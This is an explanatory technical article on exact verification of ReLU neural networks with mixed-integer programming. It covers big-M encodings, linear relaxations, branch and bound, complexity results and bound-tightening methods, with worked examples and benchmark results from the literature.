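# Exact Solvers for Mixed-Integer Programs That Encode Neural Networks

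## Neural network verification as a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has some property on every input in a given range, or finding an input where the property fails. Testing cannot prove that the property holds, because even a small range contains infinitely many inputs and testing can check only finitely many.

A much-used example is the set of 45 networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied in *Reluplex*. The networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". Among other properties, they checked that the clear-of-conflict score never rises above 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Although each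 network has only 300 neurons, proving this for 41 of them took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on the other four ran out of time.

Each ReLU neuron computes y, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and passes on a = max(0, y). The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at zero, so a whole network of such neurons is piecewise linear. If we fix which neurons are on (y above zero) and which are off, the output is a linear function of the input. Recording each neuron's state with a 0-or-1 variable turns verification into a mixed-integer program, which is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Software for solving such programs has existed for decades. Gurobi and SCIP are generic solvers, meaning that they accept any mixed-integer program and receive no information about whether it came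 from a network.

Generic solvers scale poorly with network size. Much of the research on exact verification therefore uses the network's layered structure, either to formulate a program that is easier for a generic solver or to build a specialized solver that replaces it.

### Verification as minimization

Let x be the input, and let each coordinate of x range over an interval, so that the allowed inputs form a box. The property becomes a single number f(x), the margin, which is positive exactly when the property holds at x. For an image classifier that should keep answering "7", the box holds all images whose pixels differ from a given picture by at most some small ε, and f is the score for "7" minus the score for a rival such as "1". Ten classes give nine margins to check. The verification problem is then

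minimize f(x) over all x in the box,

and the property holds if the minimum is above zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) states it in this form. Some papers accept a minimum of exactly zero as well, which makes no practical difference.

A solver rarely needs the exact minimum of f. It works with an upper and a lower bound on the minimum, which it tightens as it runs. The margin at any input in the box is an upper bound, and if it is zero or less, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. A lower bound is a value that f provably never falls below anywhere in the box, and once it is above zero, the property holds. Lower bounds are harder to obtain. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) points out that an unsafe answer needs a witness, while a safe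 answer has to establish an inequality for every point in the box. Gradient-descent attacks often find good upper bounds in well under a second, but they never produce a lower bound. Mixed-integer programming does provide lower bounds, and proving them takes most of the effort.

### The big-M encoding

Suppose that for some neuron we have pre-activation bounds, that is, numbers l and u with a proof that l ≤ y ≤ u for every allowed input. Suppose also that l is below 0 and u above 0. The big-M encoding ties the neuron's output a to a binary variable z with four linear constraints:

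- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ y
- a ≤ y − l(1 − z)
- a ≤ uz

The first two constraints keep a on or above the graph of the ReLU. The other two force it down onto the graph, and z selects which of them does so. When z = 1, the neuron is on. The third constraint becomes a ≤ y, which together with a ≥ y gives a = y, and a ≥ 0 then forces y ≥ 0. The fourth becomes a ≤ u, which always holds. When z = 0, the neuron is off. The fourth constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ y forces y ≤ 0. The third becomes a ≤ y − l, which a = 0 satisfies because y − l is never negative. (At y = 0, either value of z is allowed and gives a = 0.) The name "big-M" comes from writing a constant M where l and u appear here, large enough to switch a constraint off.

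Four such constraints per neuron, together with the equations that define each y from the previous layer, describe the network exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives the case-by-case proof, which depends on the bounds being valid. If u is too small, the program silently excludes inputs on which the neuron exceeds u, and the solver may "prove" a false property. Valid finite bounds also require a bounded input range (Sälzer and Lange, 2022, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*), which the box provides.

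Researchers have since found stronger encodings, but most papers still use big-M, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute the bounds l and u. If a neuron's incoming value lies between p and q and has weight w, its largest possible contribution to y is wq when w is positive and wp when w is negative. The sum of the largest contributions plus the constant is u, and the sum of the smallest plus the constant is l. One pass through the layers bounds every neuron in the network and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds can be looser than necessary because interval arithmetic treats each incoming value as if it could reach its extreme regardless of the others.

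The quality of these bounds matters in two ways. First, it affects the size of the program by determining how many neurons need a binary variable. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on, so a = y, and a neuron with u ≤ 0 is always off, so a = 0. Such neurons are called stable. Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need a binary variable.

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, counted the unstable neurons in a standard set of digit classifiers with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. An average instance had about 756 ReLU neurons. For the same network and property, interval bounds left 634 of them unstable. CROWN, which passes linear functions instead of intervals through the layers, left 302. Optimization-based bound tightening, which minimizes and maximizes each y in a separate problem, left 102. Removing a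 binary variable halves the number of on/off patterns a solver might have to consider, so going from 634 to 102 reduces that number by a factor of 2^532.

### The triangle relaxation

The bounds also affect how much a solver can prove before it fixes any binary variables. Solvers begin with a relaxation, an easier problem that also allows points the original excludes, so its minimum is a lower bound on the original minimum. The usual relaxation lets each z take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program that is easier to solve.

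What does a neuron look like in that relaxation? Multiply the third constraint by u and the fourth by −l. Both factors are positive, so the inequalities keep their direction:

- ua ≤ uy − ul + ulz
- −la ≤ −ulz

Add the two lines and z cancels, which leaves (u − l)a ≤ u(y − l), or

a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ y, it bounds a triangle in the (y, a) plane. The true ReLU follows the two lower sides, while the relaxation allows every point in the triangle. Verification papers such as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also call the relaxation the Planet relaxation, after a 2017 verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers.

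The error is largest at y = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width u − l. Zhao and colleagues measured an average width of about 2,028 with interval bounds and about 12.9 with optimization-based tightening. The error can therefore reach about 507 for a neuron of the first width and about 3.2 for one of the second. A relaxation built from hundreds of neurons of the first width will rarely give a useful lower bound.

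The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU in terms of y alone. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) note in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the big-M encoding is ideal for a ReLU with a single input, meaning that z equals 0 or 1 at every corner of its relaxation. But y is itself a sum of many inputs, and the encoding may not be ideal in that case.

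### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to solve by hand has most of these features. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

- y1 = x1 + x2
- y2 = x1 − x2
- f = 3 − ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2)

Is f always positive?

Interval arithmetic puts both y1 and y2 between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and f ≥ 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This bound doesn't settle whether the property holds. It is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same x2, and y1 reaches 2 only at x2 = 1 while y2 reaches 2 only at x2 = −1.

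The linear relaxation does better. With l = −2 and u = 2 the slanted side of the triangle is a ≤ y/2 + 1. Adding it up for both neurons gives

a1 + a2 ≤ (y1 + y2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

because x2 cancels. So f ≥ 0. This is closer, but the property asks for a margin above zero, and the relaxation has points where f is exactly 0. One of them is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with a1 = a2 = 1.5. The real network at that input has a1 = a2 = 1 and f = 1.

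The true minimum is 1. When both neurons are on, the two outputs add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is on, its output is at most 2. The property holds, but neither method so far could prove it.

Intervals and the linear relaxation are both incomplete verifiers, meaning that they either prove the property or return "don't know", which leaves open whether the property is true. An incomplete verifier is sometimes enough. If the constant in f had been 3.5 instead of 3, the relaxation would have given f ≥ 0.5 and proved the property, while intervals would still have failed, with a lower bound of −0.5. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

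The condition about arithmetic matters in practice because Gurobi and most verifiers compute in floating point. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions of the yearly contest allowed counterexamples to violate the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could contradict each other and both count as right. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they put counterexamples whose outputs miss it by up to 0.0001 in a separate category.

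### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to make an incomplete method complete. It splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and discards those already proven. A generic solver splits on the binary variables. It solves the linear relaxation of the full problem, picks a z with a fractional value, and solves the relaxation again, once with that z fixed to 0 and once with it fixed to 1. Repeating this builds a tree. The solver drops a branch when its relaxation has no solution or its lower bound is at least as high as the best upper bound found so far. In verification, it can also drop a branch once its lower bound is above zero. The lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest lower bound among the tree's leaves. Modern solvers also use preprocessing, cutting planes, and heuristics that look for good solutions early.

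In the two-neuron network, the relaxation reaches its minimum of 0 at every point with x1 = 1. A simplex solver returns an endpoint of that edge, such as x1 = 1, x2 = −1. There y1 = 0 and y2 = 2, and the relaxation sets a1 = 1, a2 = 2, z1 = 1/2 and z2 = 1. The real network gives f = 1 at this input, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. After one linear program, the true minimum is therefore known to lie between 0 and 1, and z1 is the variable to branch on because its value is fractional.

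| Case | First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no split | a1 ≤ y1/2 + 1 | a2 ≤ y2/2 + 1 | 0 |
| z1 = 0 | a1 = 0 | a2 ≤ y2/2 + 1 | 1 (leaf) |
| z1 = 1 | a1 = y1 | a2 ≤ y2/2 + 1 | 0 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0 | a1 = y1 | a2 = 0 | 1 (leaf) |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 1 | a1 = y1 | a2 = y2 | 1 (leaf) |

With the first neuron off, only a2 remains, and it is at most 2, so f ≥ 1 and the solver can close this case without branching on the second neuron. With the first neuron on, the outputs sum to at most (3·x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, so the lower bound stays at 0 and the solver has to branch on the second neuron. Every leaf then has a lower bound of 1, equal to the upper bound, so the minimum is exactly 1. The search used three leaves instead of one for each of the four on/off patterns.

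Specialized verifiers use the same branch-and-bound loop with different components. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a version in which a fast approximate verifier replaces the linear programming solver for bounding each case, and a heuristic picks the next ReLU to split into on and off cases. Splitting a neuron at y = 0 is equivalent to setting z to 0 or 1.

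### Why generic solvers get stuck

Two neurons need only three leaves, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Suppose we put k copies of the network side by side, each with its own inputs, and let F be the sum of their outputs. The true minimum of F is k, and we want to prove that F > k − 1/2. In any on/off pattern where no copy has both neurons off, every copy must reach its full bound of 1 before the leaf can close. Plain branch and bound on this relaxation therefore needs at least 3^k leaves, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 copies, or 40 neurons.

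The copies are independent, so a person would solve each one separately, and a good generic solver may detect this and do the same. A trained network can't be split up this way because its layers are dense, with every neuron taking a weighted sum of all the neurons in the previous layer. Two neighboring layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them, and typically almost none are zero. Generic solvers get much of their speed from constraints that involve only a few variables, where fixing one variable forces several others. In a dense layer, fixing one neuron changes only one of the 256 terms in each sum of the next layer, so the lower bound rises slightly and nothing else becomes fixed. Each linear program is also slower to solve because the solver has to process all those coefficients at every node of the tree.

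The big-M relaxation gets looser as neurons take more inputs. In the example, the point x1 = 1, x2 = −1 is a corner of the box where y1 is exactly 0, yet the relaxation allowed a1 = 1. Anderson and colleagues generalize this to a neuron that sums an even number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1. At the corner where the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the sum is 0 and the best possible convex relaxation gives an output of exactly 0, but the big-M relaxation allows n/2 because the triangle depends on the inputs only through their sum. The error is 1 with two inputs, as in the example, and 128 with 256 inputs. In a deep network, these errors feed into the next layer, whose bounds have to be wide enough to cover them.

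Early experiments are consistent with this. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Every query had a solution, so the solver only had to find an input that satisfied it. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Their own solver, Reluplex, which handles ReLU constraints directly, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

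However, this comparison was somewhat unfair to Gurobi, because the encoding used one very large constant M for every neuron instead of proper bounds. A triangle with l = −M and u = M allows an output of M/2 at y = 0, so the relaxation barely constrains the output. The 2017 failure was partly due to this encoding, and better bounds fix that part of the problem.

Zhao and colleagues, who work on mixed-integer methods themselves, write that using off-the-shelf solvers "is not a scalable approach". Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses a mixed-integer formulation with tight bounds only for smaller networks. For larger ones, it relies on its own branch and bound.

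### Worst-case hardness

Even a cleverer solver probably can't avoid the exponential tree on every network. Katz and colleagues showed that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. For a clause whose literals are inputs q1, q2 and q3, each equal to 0 or 1, one ReLU computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum of these terms over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A few more ReLUs handle inputs strictly between 0 and 1. An algorithm that could always tell quickly whether the network reaches that total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

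Katz and colleagues concluded that the verification problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and closed them. Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short certificate that a violating input exists. Katz and colleagues used the input itself, without showing that it can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, a linear program can check whether a matching violating input exists, so a network with k unstable neurons can be verified with at most 2^k linear programs, whatever its size. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

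Soltanalian showed that verification can remain hard even after random noise is added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 1/2048 for weights of size at most 1. Unless randomized algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently, no verifier that is always right can have polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way. This result addresses a version of the concern that hardness proofs, which use artificial networks, depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce. The theorem still concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

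The most naive exact verification method enumerates every region on which the network is linear. For d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per layer, it takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) showed that this method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* disproved the hypothesis by giving a method that takes less than exponential time, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time. The optimality claim is therefore unsupported, although nobody has yet built a better verifier as a result. The NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP is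 still open.

A faster 3-SAT algorithm also does not by itself give a faster verifier. The translation above turns formulas into networks, but a verifier would need to turn networks into formulas. Such a translation exists, because verification is in NP, but it has to encode all the arithmetic on the weights in true/false variables. If a network with n unstable neurons became a formula with n² variables, an algorithm that is slightly better than exponential in n² could still be slower than trying all 2^n patterns. The new algorithms are also impractical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

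## Tightening neuron bounds layer by layer

Optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT) treats each neuron as a separate verification problem, using a solver to find the neuron's minimum and maximum values. In the digit classifiers above, it left only 102 unstable neurons, compared with 634 for interval bounds. However, a network with 1,000 neurons can need 2,000 optimization problems solved before verification of the property itself begins.

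The solver works forward from the input, because the encoding of a neuron in layer 5 needs bounds for layers 1 to 4. The first hidden layer needs no optimization, because its neurons are weighted sums of inputs that vary independently and interval arithmetic gives their exact range. For a neuron in a later layer, the subproblem includes only the layers before it, since the layers after it cannot affect its value.

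Each subproblem has two versions, and both give valid bounds. If the solver keeps the binary variables, it finds the neuron's exact range, but each subproblem is a mixed-integer program, and for the last layers it is almost as large as the original problem. If the solver relaxes them, each subproblem is a linear program, which is much faster to solve but gives looser bounds.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the difference if we add a second-layer neuron y3 = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) − c, where c is a constant. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on the sum of the two ReLUs, and the linear relaxation gives 3, but the sum never exceeds 2.

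| c | Upper bound on y3 from intervals | From a linear program | From an integer program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A negative upper bound means that the neuron is stable. Intervals are enough to prove this when c = 4.5, but c = 3.5 requires a linear program and c = 2.5 requires the integer program. When c = 1.5, the neuron is unstable, so no method can remove its binary variable, although a smaller u still tightens its triangle relaxation.

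### Progressive tightening in MIPVerify

In the first row of the table, the linear program and the integer program are unnecessary, because once u is below zero the encoding is just a = 0, whether u is −0.5 or −2.5. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents MIPVerify, a verifier built around this observation. For each neuron, MIPVerify runs the bounding procedures from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one proves the neuron stable.

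The full sequence goes from intervals to linear programs to integer programs. The 2017 experiments stopped at linear programs, and an appendix describes the integer version, which two earlier verifiers had used. The appendix also explains that an integer program is useful here even if it is stopped early, correcting a belief that it must run to the end. While a solver maximizes y, it always has a proven upper bound on the maximum, and that bound is a valid u. According to MIPVerify's *Core Operations*, the software's tightening routine returns early once a bound passes a cutoff, and at the time limit it keeps the better of the solver's proven bound and the interval bound.

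Tjeng and colleagues tested each idea by removing them one at a time on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The complete verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, of which 3.44 were spent computing bounds. When they skipped the interval step and used linear programs for every neuron, the average rose to 7.77 seconds. Computing the bounds once for all possible images, instead of separately for the small box around each image, raised the average to 58 seconds, plus about an hour of preparation. The largest slowdown came from replacing both −l and u in the encoding with whichever was larger, which took about 4,600 seconds per image.

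With everything enabled, Gurobi settled more than 95% of the images without branching on any binary variable, so nearly all the work was now in computing the bounds rather than in the search.

The largest network in the paper has 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than complete verifiers had handled before. It classifies small color photographs from CIFAR-10, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of them. The task was easier than the network's size suggests, because its developers had trained it for provable robustness, which left only 1,906 neurons unstable for an average image. The network also misclassified 73% of the test images even without any perturbation.

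Two other networks in the paper share an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the one with 121 unstable neurons on average, and 136 seconds for the one with 546. For a network with only 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, it took 312 seconds and timed out on 16% of images. Newer verifiers show the same pattern. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on a network with the same 107,496 ReLUs and the same kind of training. The verifier decided every image, taking about two seconds each. On a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs and no special training, it left half of the images undecided even with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

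### The rolling horizon

Methods that relax each neuron separately share a limit on how tight their bounds can be. OBBT with linear programs reaches this limit, and α-CROWN, which improves CROWN's linear functions by gradient descent, can at best match it. To get tighter bounds, Zhao and colleagues kept the binary variables. They cut the network into overlapping windows of layers to keep the integer programs manageable.

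A window runs from layer s to layer t, and its purpose is to bound the neurons in layer t. Let y⁽ⁱ⁾ be the pre-activations of layer i and x⁽ⁱ⁾ its outputs, with x⁽⁰⁾ as the network's input. For the k-th neuron of layer t, the solver maximizes and then minimizes its pre-activation subject to

- y⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for i = s+1, …, t
- x⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(y⁽ⁱ⁾) for i = s+1, …, t−1, in the big-M encoding
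- the bounds already known for every x and y in the window.

The layers before s enter the window problem only through the bounds on x⁽ˢ⁾. So x⁽ˢ⁾ can be any point in the box those bounds define, including combinations that the real network never produces, such as two neurons both at their maximum when no input puts them there together. The window problem allows every point the full network does as well as these extra ones, so its bounds are valid but may be looser than those computed from the full depth.

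The horizon H is the largest number of weight layers that a window may contain, so the window for layer t starts at s = max(0, t − H). For a network with four hidden layers and an output layer, the windows are:

| Horizon | Window for layer 2 | Window for layer 3 | Window for layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

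Layer 1 needs no window because interval bounds are already exact there. With a horizon of H = 4, every window reaches back to the input, so the procedure is ordinary full-depth OBBT. With a shorter horizon, early layers still have some effect on later ones because each window starts from bounds that previous windows tightened.

Like MIPVerify, the method of Zhao and colleagues stops tightening a neuron's bounds once the neuron is proven stable. The solver stops maximizing y when the proven upper bound on y falls to zero, and stops minimizing y when the lower bound rises above zero.

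Each subproblem also has a limit of 30 seconds, chosen because many bounds barely improved after that. When the solver reaches the limit, it keeps the best bound it has proven. Without the limit, the later layers of one test problem took so long (over four hours) that each subproblem needed 24 threads instead of 2. The limit made little difference to how many neurons became stable.

The subproblems within a layer don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. Each hidden layer had 256 neurons, so the experiment requested 512 CPU threads, two per neuron. Maximizing and minimizing take at most 30 seconds each, so a whole layer takes at most a minute.

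### Results on the digit classifiers

The test set was mnist_fc, a VNN-COMP benchmark of 90 instances on networks with two, four or six hidden layers. The software that computes α-CROWN bounds returned errors on five instances, so the comparison covers 85. In every run Gurobi solved the same final mixed-integer program, and only the bounds in it differed. Each run had 20 minutes in total to tighten the bounds and solve the program.

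| Bounds | Unstable neurons | Instances solved | Tightening (s) | Solving (s) | Total (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 633.5 | 37 | 3.5 | 708.6 | 712.1 |
| CROWN | 301.6 | 62 | 3.5 | 345.9 | 349.4 |
| α-CROWN | 269.4 | 61 | 4.9 | 340.7 | 345.7 |
| Full-depth OBBT | 102.1 | 79 | 121.2 | 81.1 | 202.3 |
| Rolling horizon | 101.8 | 80 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 154.9 |

(Neuron counts and times are averages. The counts fit a total that leaves out each network's first hidden layer.)

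The rolling horizon took about 85 seconds longer than α-CROWN to tighten the bounds, but it reduced solving time by about 276 seconds. It also solved 19 more instances, including instance 48, which no complete verifier in the competition had solved, and which it solved within five minutes. It solved two others, 78 and 83, that had been hard for the leading verifiers. Smaller improvements in the bounds don't always help. α-CROWN's bounds are tighter than CROWN's, but Gurobi solved one fewer instance with them.

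A shorter window can do as well as the full depth when the solver has a 30-second limit, because it returns whatever bound it has proven by then. With unlimited time, the full-depth bounds would be at least as tight, since the full-depth subproblem contains all of the window's constraints and more. But a deeper subproblem also has more binary variables and a larger linear program at every node of its search tree, so its proven bound after 30 seconds may still be far from the exact one. The smaller problem has a looser optimum, but the solver gets closer to it. On average, the rolling horizon's bounds were slightly narrower, with a width of 12.4 against 12.9 for the full depth.

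However, this comparison is a weak test of short windows. Zhao and colleagues used a horizon of 2 for networks with two hidden layers, 3 for those with four and 5 for those with six. Their formula gives the smallest networks the same windows as full-depth OBBT. In the others, only the last hidden layer's window differs, and it is one layer shorter. So the experiment shows that dropping one layer from one window saves about a quarter of the tightening time without visibly reducing the number of instances solved.

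Much shorter windows can fail. On instance 48, a horizon of 3 made almost as many neurons stable as the full depth, but a horizon of 2 made none stable in the third and fourth hidden layers. Dropping a layer also weakened the final program's linear relaxation in the main experiment. The relaxation's average lower bound on the margin was −24.8 with the rolling horizon's bounds, compared with −0.6 with full-depth bounds, which is close to the zero needed for a proof.

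The times in the table also depend heavily on hardware. Ninety seconds on 512 threads is up to 13 hours of single-threaded work, while α-CROWN took under five seconds on one GPU. A desktop machine with 16 threads could take 48 minutes to solve the same subproblems if the work divides evenly, which is well over the 20-minute limit. The networks were also just narrow enough for every neuron in a layer to have its own pair of threads. On the same cluster, a layer with 10,000 unstable neurons would need about 40 rounds of up to a minute each.

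Even on the cluster, the faster methods (intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN) settled more instances than OBBT in the first part of the time limit, because many instances are easy and don't need tighter bounds. OBBT overtook them only later, on the harder instances. It therefore makes sense to try a faster method first and tighten the bounds only for the instances it leaves unsettled.

### When tightening pays for itself

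Depth is one of the main reasons to spend time tightening bounds. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that interval bounds typically grow exponentially from layer to layer, as do the coefficients of the big-M encoding. A shallow network has few layers in which the error can grow.

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off on 96 networks that classify digits, including some with 2 layers of 800 neurons and others with 10 layers of 100. They computed bounds with integer programs, linear programs, and a "naive" formula that is coarser than interval arithmetic because it uses only the largest bound in the previous layer. They allowed up to an hour for each subproblem. They then used each set of bounds to verify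 one network of each shape around ten images, again allowing an hour per problem.

The solver solved the most problems to optimality with integer-program bounds, followed by linear-program bounds. Linear programs did better overall if a 1% gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds was acceptable. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, but naive bounds were just as good on the shallower networks, and integer programs gave the best results on the deepest ones. The researchers also suggest a mixture, with naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs at the end. The hour allowed for verification did not include the time spent on tightening. This favors integer programs, so linear programs would probably compare better if that time were counted.

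This advice seems to contradict the mnist_fc results, where integer programs left far fewer neurons unstable than α-CROWN did. Part of the explanation may be that Badilla and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on large weights and then set small weights to zero. Both steps make good bounds easier to compute. They also compared the sizes of the bounds, and those from linear and integer programs were close, differing by at most a factor of two. But a small change in a bound can matter a lot when it crosses zero, because a neuron whose u falls from 0.1 to −0.1 no longer needs a binary variable.

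The balance changes again when one set of bounds is reused for many problems. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) studied small networks that control a physical system by reading its state and choosing the next action. To find which states the system can reach after four steps, they chained four copies of the network, with the system's linear equations of motion in between. A small controller with six layers of 10 neurons thus becomes a 24-layer network.

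They trained 100 such controllers and asked, for each one, how far the system could get in a random direction after four steps.

| Bounds | Tightening (s) | Solving (s) | Solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| One-layer rolling horizon | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
| Linear programs | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, stronger encoding | 85 | 272 | 96 |
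| Integer programs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. For a single direction, integer programs are the slowest choice in the table, with over 1,100 seconds in total. But a useful description of where the system can end up needs many directions, and the bounds are the same for all of them. By these averages, integer programs are the cheapest option from the fourth direction on. This system has four state variables, and closing off a region in four dimensions takes at least five directions. (The integer-program bounds already give a box around the reachable states, which may be enough to show that the controller is safe.)

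The one-layer rolling horizon was fast but solved no more problems than interval bounds did, which is more evidence against very short windows. α-CROWN took longer than ordinary linear programs here and still gave looser bounds. In theory it can match their bounds, but on a problem this deep its gradient descent takes longer to converge than the linear programs take to solve.

Sosnin and Tsay also plotted how the bounds change over time for a similar controller. A good controller brings the system back to its target, so the range of possible states should shrink at each step. Only the integer-program bounds shrank, while the bounds from every other method grew exponentially, although much more slowly for the tighter methods than for intervals.

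For controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, the gain was much smaller. Interval bounds were enough to solve all 100 problems in about 63 seconds each. Bounds from integer programs cut that to 8 seconds but first took 431 seconds to compute, which saves time overall only from the eighth direction on. Tightening also helped less when the network was a small part of the problem. In a second test, which measured the largest difference between the network and the conventional controller it imitates, integer programs raised the number of deep controllers solved only from 67 to 73. Most of the difficulty in that test probably came from encoding the conventional controller, which better neuron bounds do not affect.

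### Using the structure of a graph

Sometimes the structure of the problem gives better bounds with almost no extra computation. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang et al., 2024) studies networks that classify graphs. In each layer, a node's new value depends on the values of its neighbors. The goal is to determine whether an attacker who may add or remove a limited number of edges can change the classification. Each possible edge gets a binary variable that multiplies the values passed along it, so the steps between layers are no longer linear, which makes CROWN and similar methods difficult to apply.

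Hojny and colleagues start from a node's real neighbors and apply only the most harmful changes that the attacker's budget allows. Ordinary interval arithmetic instead sets every edge to whichever state is worst for the bound, as if the attacker could rewire the whole graph. In a six-node example with a budget of three changes, their method shrinks the range for one node from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. They can also repeat the calculation inside the branch-and-bound tree, where some edges are already fixed and part of the budget is used. After four branching decisions in the same example, the range is [−1, 4].

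The first calculation takes about 0.005 seconds. It cut SCIP's average time from 606 to 231 seconds on ENZYMES, a benchmark with 600 graphs, and helped SCIP solve 266 more problems within its two-hour limit across two benchmarks. OBBT with linear programs gave even tighter bounds, but they did not make SCIP any faster on robust instances.

Tighter bounds even slowed Gurobi on the other benchmark, MUTAG, from an average of 35 seconds to 60. Only 44 of the 1,589 problems were robust. For the others, the solver just had to find a successful attack, and a better lower bound doesn't help with that. Repeating the calculation inside the tree had mixed results for a similar reason. It was slightly slower overall, but on the 44 robust MUTAG problems it cut SCIP's average from 336 to 238 seconds. Hojny and colleagues suggest running both versions in parallel.

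### Work since 2025

Liao and colleagues keep all the layers before a neuron but make the integer programs smaller by giving binary variables only to the few ReLUs that matter most for its bound and relaxing the rest. They use these programs only on instances that α,β-CROWN does not settle within a short time limit. A refined version of α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds with integer programs, but it uses a binary variable for every unstable neuron. Liao and colleagues report that it works only for networks with up to about 2,000 ReLUs.

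Constraints that link several neurons can also tighten bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds such constraints to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, for a selected subset of neurons. This tightened the bounds but made simple queries slower. Similarly, bounds that take little computation were better on the easy mnist_fc instances.

*Clip-and-Verify* tightens neuron bounds during branch and bound in a bound-propagation verifier. In each branch, it uses linear constraints to exclude inputs that are already verified or irrelevant and to improve bounds throughout the network.

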